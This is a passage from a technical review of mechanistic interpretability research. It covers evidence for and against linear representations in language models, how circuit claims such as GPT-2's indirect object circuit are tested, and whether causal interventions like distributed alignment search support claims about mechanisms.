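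Newer experiments make the circle look more like seven separate directions. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, but steering by the part of the difference between early and late activations that lies off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

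Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes to an early activation affect a late layer. The effect was weakest along seven spokes, one for each day, and stronger between them. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation varied mainly along the spokes rather than from one to another. This resembles Olah's example of the ambiguous Monday, so the days of the week, the best-known counterexample to one-dimensional features, also provide some support for treating intensity as scaling.

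### Onion representations

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state, provide a clearer exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30. If every position had its own subspace, a researcher could replace the symbol at one position by changing only that position's subspace.

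This worked in large networks and failed in small ones. The small networks seem to give each symbol the same direction wherever it occurs, and to mark its position by length. In simplified form, the state for "cab" is

h = 1·c + 0.1·a + 0.01·b

The output layer picks the largest component, "c". The network then receives "c" as its next input and removes it from the state, which leaves "a" as the largest component. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. They tested this account by replacing symbols in a way that assumes the components are scaled like this. They compared the results with two linear accounts, one with a subspace for each symbol and one with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols.

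| Size of the network's state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion representation violates the idea that scaling a concept's vector changes the concept's intensity, because 0.1·c means a definite "c" in second place, not a weak or doubtful "c". Concepts still combine by addition, since the state is a sum. In networks with a state of 64 numbers, probes that removed one symbol at a time could read the sequence, but ordinary probes that tried to read it all at once could not.

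The result refutes the strong form, at least as a claim about networks in general, but it is weaker evidence about language models. The onion suits only tasks that need the items in order, the clear cases are tiny networks, and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. A high onion score also does not establish that a network uses the onion, because the method scored 94% even on the largest networks, which have linear subspaces.

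### One vector for four tasks

In November 2026, John Hewitt of Columbia University produced counterexamples in ordinary language models in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026). He aimed to break each of Olah's tenets using common steering goals, such as making responses negative in tone. He found the vectors by gradient descent. The training objective rewards a vector for making the desired responses more likely and penalises it, using the KL divergence, for moving the model's output probabilities too far from a reference.

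In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one vector v together with four strengths. Adding α₁v steers the model towards the first task alone, α₂v towards the second alone, and so on. Under intensity as scaling, we would expect the different strengths to produce more or less of one behaviour. In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Under composition as addition, we would expect the sum to produce both original behaviours.

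A few neurons are enough to make this possible. If x is the strength of the vector, then

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

is 1 at x = 2 and zero below 1 and above 3. Later layers that contain such combinations can switch a behaviour on at one strength and off again at a higher one. Similarly, ReLU(x + y − 1) stays at zero when either of two inputs is 1 and the other is 0, but becomes positive when both are 1. The surprise is that models trained only on language contain enough of this machinery for an optimizer to exploit.

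The experiments weaken the claim in its intervention sense, because testing a steering vector at one strength does not show what it will do at another strength or in combination with a second vector. They are less direct evidence about how models represent concepts when nobody is steering them. Even if every concept has a direction, not every direction has to stand for one concept, and an optimizer can search thousands of dimensions for a direction that stands for none. Hewitt himself allows that some directions may be truly linear.

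### Whether "natural" has a definition

Hewitt rejects the objection that vectors found this way are less natural than SAE latents or differences of means (the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it). He calls averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces odd objects too, and cites evidence that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define it.

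It is circular to define a natural vector as one that changes only a concept's intensity when scaled and only adds the concept when added. The tenets would then hold for natural vectors whatever the experiments found.

The word pairs that Park and colleagues used suggest a better definition, in which a vector is natural if it matches the change in activation when one concept in the text changes and nothing else does. This definition doesn't mention scaling or addition, so the tenets could still be false. But it requires a list of concepts, and researchers haven't agreed on how to make one.

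A third option is to judge the steered activation instead of the vector. Steering would count as natural if h + αv lies within the range of activations the model produces on ordinary text. This criterion needs no list of concepts and is not circular, though someone has to choose the texts and decide how to measure the range. The sensitivity test Gupta and colleagues used could help, since earlier work found that ordinary activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect. A strict version of the criterion would exclude some successful steering, because steering can work even when it pushes activations well beyond their usual range.

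The third definition also suggests repeating Hewitt's search with a penalty for leaving the ordinary range. If the search still found one vector for four tasks, the objection would fail. If a thorough search found none, that would suggest the tenets hold roughly within the range but not outside it.

### What to assume and what to test

Linear methods have worked for enough concepts to be a sensible first choice. But the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is no longer a safe assumption, and the weak form is too loose to justify using a linear method on any particular concept. Lee and colleagues propose replacing both with a claim about one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear map, W·h + b, predicts it from the activation h with an average error below a stated tolerance. The claim that the model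 uses this representation is separate, and requires an intervention that changes the output in the way the feature predicts.

Each half of the claim needs its own checks. If a probe fails, a researcher should try other descriptions of the concept, as in the Othello case, and then a non-linear probe, before concluding that the information is missing. A researcher who steers a model should test every strength they intend to use, and should test vectors together if they will be used together. Hewitt cites two earlier studies that found it difficult to steer several concepts at once, and those results did not depend on vectors designed to go wrong.

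## What counts as a circuit and how a circuit claim is tested

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how a network computes one feature from another. To explain this, researchers represent the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, MLP blocks or SAE latents, and an edge means that one component reads another's output. A circuit is a small subgraph that carries out a particular task.

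A circuit claim has two halves, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls the "where" and the "what". The "where" is the subgraph of parts and connections that matter. The "what" explains what each part computes and how the steps form an algorithm. Many definitions cover only the "where". The benchmark *MIB* (2025), for example, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges. Most standard tests also check only the subgraph, so a circuit can pass them even if the claims about what its parts compute are all wrong.

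### The indirect object identification circuit

The most studied example comes from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave it prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The average was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John", and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

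A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 Small does this with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about "John" to the position after the first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
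| Induction heads | Do the same job with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are ablated |

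Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces what one head sends to particular later parts of the model with what it sends on a sentence with three different names. A large fall in the logit difference means that the path matters. They first found three heads, the name movers, that strongly raised the logit difference directly, and then looked for the heads that influenced those three.

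The evidence for what each group of heads does varies in strength, and it is strong for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would write if they attended entirely to a given name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The duplicate token and induction heads passed a more demanding test. Patching in their activations from sentences with an altered position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8%. These heads therefore pass later heads the position of the repeated name rather than its identity.

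Other parts of the account are less complete. Wang and colleagues did not establish how the duplicate token heads detect a match, and they left the MLP blocks running when testing the circuit. When they removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

Wang and colleagues also used the account to predict a failure. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. After they inserted "Mary had a good day", the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%. Predicting behaviour on a new kind of sentence is a step towards the fourth level of claim, although they point out that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

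### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the subgraph. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. To ablate a head, researchers replace its activation with its average over sentences that have the same template but three different names. F(C) is the average logit difference when they ablate every head outside C, and M∖K is the model with the parts in K ablated.

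1. **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
2. **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts in C.
3. **Minimality:** for every part v in C, there should be some set K of other parts in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The second criterion catches redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, A and B, and gives the right answer if either works. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate A, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still gives the right answer because of B. This difference shows that the circuit is incomplete. Redundancy also explains the form of the third criterion. If the circuit contains both A and B, removing one part of A changes nothing, so a fair test of that part has to remove B first.

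The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. It did worse on completeness. That test can't cover every subset of heads, since 26 heads alone have 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a search for bad cases found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every head met the minimality criterion, though the least important changed the score by only about 1%.

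Faithfulness alone is a poor test of a circuit. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the model's average more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of only 0.1. Ablating random sets of components showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, although the search for bad cases found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

None of the three criteria tests whether a circuit's parts also serve other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines this in five models. When circuits consisted of whole components, ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit, because the circuits shared most of their MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

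### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with small changes of method. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit in terms of edges but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they ablated with activations from another sentence instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every position.

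The percentage of the model's performance that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after calculating it. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives a substantially higher figure for their circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore score well on average and still fail to match the model on many prompts. Some researchers now look for a separate circuit for each prompt, which avoids the averaging, but Barez and colleagues distinguish this from finding a circuit for the task as a whole.

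Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher specifies a circuit by its edges, the test should ablate edges. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected parts, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

What the circuit has to explain depends on which activations are used as replacements. All the sentences in this task call for a name, so averaging activations over them preserves that information, much as patching between "Italy" and "France" preserves the fact that the answer is a city. Setting activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit then has to include whatever makes the model expect a name.

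Miller and colleagues showed that the problem remains even when the algorithm is known. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One Tracr model calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing this connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. But setting the activation to zero removes information the model needs. The program therefore has two correct circuits, depending on the ablation method, and a faithfulness score means little unless that method is reported.

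### Turning the criteria into statistical tests

The original criteria do not specify how small a gap should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced them with three tests that a circuit can pass or fail.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
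- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge, which the researchers simulate by adding random paths to the circuit.

Two circuits in Tracr models passed all three tests. Four circuits found in trained transformers did less well. An induction circuit passed the second and third tests, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the third, and the indirect object circuit and a circuit for comparing years failed all three. Researchers could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

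A circuit can nearly match the model and still fail the equivalence test, because the test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input would fail, while one that did much better on half the inputs and much worse on the rest would pass. Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, and found that the indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. So the heads that Wang and colleagues found are far from arbitrary, but they are not a self-contained module that does the whole task and nothing else. This seems to be normal, since Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

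### Backup parts and counterweights

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer increases another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that such compensation occurs across ordinary training text but is imperfect and noisy.

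Compensation makes ablation results hard to interpret. A small drop in performance may mean that the ablated part does little, or that it does a lot and other parts took over its function. Compensation also makes it unclear whether the backup parts belong to the mechanism in the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some later parts always push against an earlier signal, and an ablation removes what they were pushing against. They write a later part's contribution to the answer as

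E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the earlier signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the signal for the opposite answer replaces it. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. The part contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is gone. A researcher who sees only these two values will think that a backup has taken over, although the part has followed the same rule throughout.

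Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. They varied λ in steps, and the formula fitted 68 of the 81 later parts they examined. Fifty-two of those 68 were counterweights, with a negative γ. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of a part's range. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, the formula fitted seven of the ten heads that the method could reach, and all seven were counterweights.

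Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts because their output vectors favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the parts are not a random sample. The formula also fails beyond λ = −1. But if the backup heads work this way, Wang and colleagues were wrong about the role of these heads, though they identified the right ones.

### How many explanations pass the tests

In a very small network, researchers can list every possible circuit instead of searching for one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every subgraph as a separate network, and 85 gave the right answer on all the validation data. For each of these circuits, they then listed the ways to assign logic gates to neurons that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 per circuit,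 which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

The same neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5.

Researchers can also begin with an algorithm and look for places in the network that match it under intervention. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

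Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and they count a circuit with a harmless extra connection as a new circuit. Their method also treats every neuron as a logic gate, although the neuron in the example is really a counter. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, apart from noise, so the data can rule out very few explanations. When they trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model learns far more than four functions, so nobody can extrapolate from these counts to GPT-2.

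More than one explanation can pass the usual tests, and there are reasons to expect the same in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions of local linearity, several circuits with few edges in common can be faithful to the same task. Each edge adds a little to the final score, and there are so many sets of edges that some must add up to almost the same total. If the model's answer outscores the alternatives by a clear margin, these small differences don't change the answer.

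### Whether a head has the role it is given

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head after three findings: removing the head hurts performance on the task, a probe can read task information from its activation, and restoring the activation restores performance. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a fourth test. If a head carries the instruction "add", moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

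In the clearest case, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions about adding and subtracting times. Ablating five attention heads damaged performance on these questions much more than on other tasks. Restoring the most important head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. When Quirke moved this head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. On its own, this result would look like a successful transfer.

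Quirke then repeated the test with two prompts that asked for the same operation, so there was no operation to transfer. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338, slightly more than before. The head had carried over general information about the source prompt, not the instruction to add. Eight heads or sets of heads, across three models, passed the first three tests, but all eight failed the fourth.

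The tests covered only about half of the planned combinations of model and task. The method can detect a transferable instruction in some conditions. For example, adding a known task vector to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is closer to the situation in the head experiments. Some part of these models may therefore still carry the operation, but the failures remove the grounds for saying that these heads carry it. Some role claims do survive a matched comparison, as the one about the position signal in the indirect object circuit did.

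### Testing the methods on known circuits

One response to these problems is to test circuit-finding methods on models whose correct circuits are known, the simplest being Tracr models. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic methods recovered it perfectly in two Tracr models. Some earlier failures of these methods therefore came from comparing their results with the wrong circuit.

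Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may not work on trained networks. *InterpBench* (2024) narrows the gap with 85 transformers trained so that their parts correspond to those of a Tracr model. Their circuits are therefore known, even though their weights come from training. The collection also includes a small transformer trained to follow a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. A method that finds this circuit has passed a useful test, but this is not evidence that GPT-2 Small uses the same circuit.

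For ordinary language models, nobody knows the true circuit, so the field compares methods using an agreed score. *MIB* ranks methods by how faithful their circuits are across a range of sizes, and keeps a test set private so that researchers cannot tune their methods to it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on this benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well. A common score makes methods comparable, which they often were not before. However, it measures only where a computation happens, and it uses the same ablation for everyone, which may not be right for every question.

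### Whether several circuits can be right

Another reply is that having many valid circuits may be harmless. Makou and colleagues make the best experimental case for this. They studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They used five sets of tokens: four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixed control. They ran an automatic search three times for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

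The circuits found for rare and common tokens looked different, but they seem to be subsets of one redundant mechanism rather than separate mechanisms. Repeated searches in the same frequency band also gave different circuits, and connections found in only one band improved performance in the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands made no reliable difference.

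Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models where ablations had confirmed that the model used different parts for each rule, the tests detected the difference. The researchers did not test for differences between token positions or between features within a component, so there could still be some specialization at those levels.

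This supports speaking of "a circuit" for a task instead of "the circuit", and giving more weight to connections that turn up in most searches. It also makes disagreement about where a circuit is less worrying. Disagreement about what it does is more serious, because it can mean that one account is wrong or that both are partial. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right.

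Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Similarly, if two accounts of a circuit predict the same result for every possible experiment, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. Often, though, their predictions differ. For example, a neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 2 can be read as an OR gate or an AND gate, and both readings fit its activations. A researcher can test them by setting the neuron to 1 and observing how later layers respond. If they respond as they do to 2, the OR reading is better, and if they respond as they do to 0, the AND reading is better. If they respond in a third way, the neuron is a counter and both readings are wrong.

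## When an intervention supports a causal claim

If patching an activation changes the output, then the activation can affect the output. Learning why is harder, because the rest of the network also reacts to the patch. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in zebra finch song disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so it does not isolate what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which is whether a component can affect the output, from causal role, which is what the component itself does. These correspond to the second and third levels of claim.

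To get from relevance to role, a researcher needs identification assumptions. Lin and Liu list some for each of the common methods.

| Method | What researchers usually report | What also has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The size of the patch's effect | The patch does not open a pathway that is normally inactive |
| SAE steering | A change in behaviour | The SAE's latents are the network's own basic units |
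| Causal abstraction | How often an algorithm predicts the result of an intervention | The match is real and not a product of the search for it |
| Probing with ablation | The damage done by the ablation | The concept is stored in one place, and the ablation removes all of it |

A high score does not show that these assumptions hold, because it could be just as high if they were false.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

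Causal abstraction is the field's most developed account of when an intervention supports a causal claim. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. To apply causal abstraction, researchers write down a complete algorithm and compare it with the network, one intervention at a time.

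Both the algorithm H and the network L count as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in an agreed set. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

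Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), and answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

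Geiger and colleagues build by hand a small network that implements this algorithm. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ represent the objects in the first pair. Both neurons are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. Together the two neurons encode B₁, and another two encode B₂ in the same way.

Suppose the network receives a matching pair followed by a non-matching pair and answers "no". A researcher then replaces the activations of the two B₂ neurons with those from a run in which the second pair matched. According to the algorithm, the answer should change to "yes". If the replacement activations come from a run in which the second pair did not match, the answer should stay "no". The algorithm is correct only if all such predictions hold, including those for changing B₁ and B₂ together.

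Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work, Geiger and others studied a network that had learned the task from examples and found no grouping of neurons that matched the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to one or more directions instead of a set of neurons.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the method they used to find the rotation. Let b be the activation on one input, the base, and s the activation at the same place on another input, the source. R is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one. The intervention replaces b with

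b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Rb gives the base's values along the chosen directions, and Rs gives the source's. Rᵀ converts the difference, Rs − Rb, into a change to the whole activation. Adding this change to b gives an activation with the source's values along the chosen directions and the base's values along every direction perpendicular to them.

To find R for the inner sum in the arithmetic example, a researcher would

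1. write down the algorithm, which first computes the inner sum and then multiplies;
2. take "2 × (3 + 5) =" as the base and "3 × (2 + 1) =" as the source, and calculate that the algorithm gives 6 when the source's sum replaces the base's;
3. run the network on the base, apply the intervention, and measure how far the output is from 6;
4. adjust R by gradient descent to reduce this error over many pairs, while leaving the network's own weights alone; and
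5. test R on new pairs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. It is a more demanding measure than effect size, because the output has to be a particular answer. But the training rewards any direction that produces the right output, even if the network doesn't use that direction without an intervention.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

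Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching along a direction can mislead. Such a patch changes the output only if the base and source inputs differ along the direction and later layers respond to changes along it. These two properties can come from unrelated parts of the direction. One part differs between the inputs, but later layers ignore it. The other part is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies between inputs, though later layers would respond if it did.

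Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant because it is always zero. Only h₃ carries the signal. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, a successful patch changes the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction patched | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
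| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row follows from the DAS formula. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so Rs − Rb is 4/√2, and Rᵀ turns this into a change of (2, 2, 0). The difference in h₁ determines the size of the change, and half of the change is in h₂, which does affect the output. The same happens for any pair of inputs, so DAS would give this direction a perfect score even though the network never uses it to copy anything.

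This can happen in real MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the indirect object task to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched in an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found to play no significant part in the task, and in the residual stream just after it.

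| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later part of the model, so there Makelov and colleagues removed whatever the main name mover heads ignore. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name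 movers' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

The most telling result came when the researchers replaced the MLP weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction in the block, and its effect was even stronger. Such a direction can therefore exist without anything the block learned in training.

This also explains why researchers could edit a fact in MLP blocks where it does not seem to be stored. Their method, ROME, slightly changes the weights of one block and can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers of GPT2-XL such an edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction, and that the edit's success depends on the part of this direction that has no effect on later layers. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where the model stores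 the fact.

### Whether the pathway is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the direction is a real feature of the network's geometry. They argued that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, and that a good method should be able to find directions that include such variation.

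Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. Everyone agrees that h₃ is the right answer in the toy network, but part of the h₃ direction has no effect on the output. When they removed this part and patched along what was left, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion too.

The 1.8 depends on the length of what is left of the direction, the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which Wu and colleagues used without rescaling. If we rescale it to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the dormant direction then passes too, because this network has a single output and so only one direction that matters to it. Either way, the test cannot separate the good direction from the bad one in the toy network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block's output has 768 dimensions.

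Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They say that a direction that switches 4.2% of answers is a failure to find anything, and that the other measure can mislead. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference for that name has fallen by about 50%, but its answer has not changed. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so three parts with an effect of this size would together change the answer. In the factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way need only match the trivial algorithm "give the source's answer", and would probably not work for any other fact.

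The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 in the toy network also carries the input, and patching along it changes the output from 1 to −3. Makelov and colleagues therefore concede that the network could be described as having two extra pathways, one adding 4 and the other subtracting 4, which normally cancel. Similarly, the MLP block might contain two signals about the names' positions that cancel out. They think this is unlikely, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly, and because, by their argument, such a direction should exist in every MLP block between two parts that communicate through the stream.

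The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the position signal in the residual stream, with an accuracy of about 70%, and concluded that the MLP activations carry hardly any of it. The groups still disagree about whether a pathway that no ordinary input activates is part of the network's mechanism. It is part of the mechanism if we want to know what the network could be made to do. But it explains nothing about how GPT-2 normally chooses between "Mary" and "John", because it is inactive on all such sentences, and Makelov and colleagues are right to exclude it for that purpose.

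### Activations the network would not produce

Dormant pathways are an extreme case of a general problem. Grant and colleagues (2026) found that altered activations always differ in non-trivial ways from those the network produces by itself. They developed a version of DAS that reduces the difference while still changing the output as intended.

Keeping a patched activation close to normal ones is sensible, but it does not guarantee that the patch uses the right pathway. In the toy network, every normal activation has the form (x, 0, x). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input can produce and which is 2.83 from the nearest normal activation. The patch that opens the dormant pathway gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 from the nearest normal activation, so choosing between the patches by distance alone would favour the wrong one.

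### Any algorithm, any network

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function φ. The intervention would compute φ(b), replace some of its entries with the corresponding entries of φ(s), and apply the inverse of φ to get an activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. If φ can be any such function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under mild conditions. The main conditions are that

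- there are countably many possible inputs, as with text;
- no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer;
- in every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it; and
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

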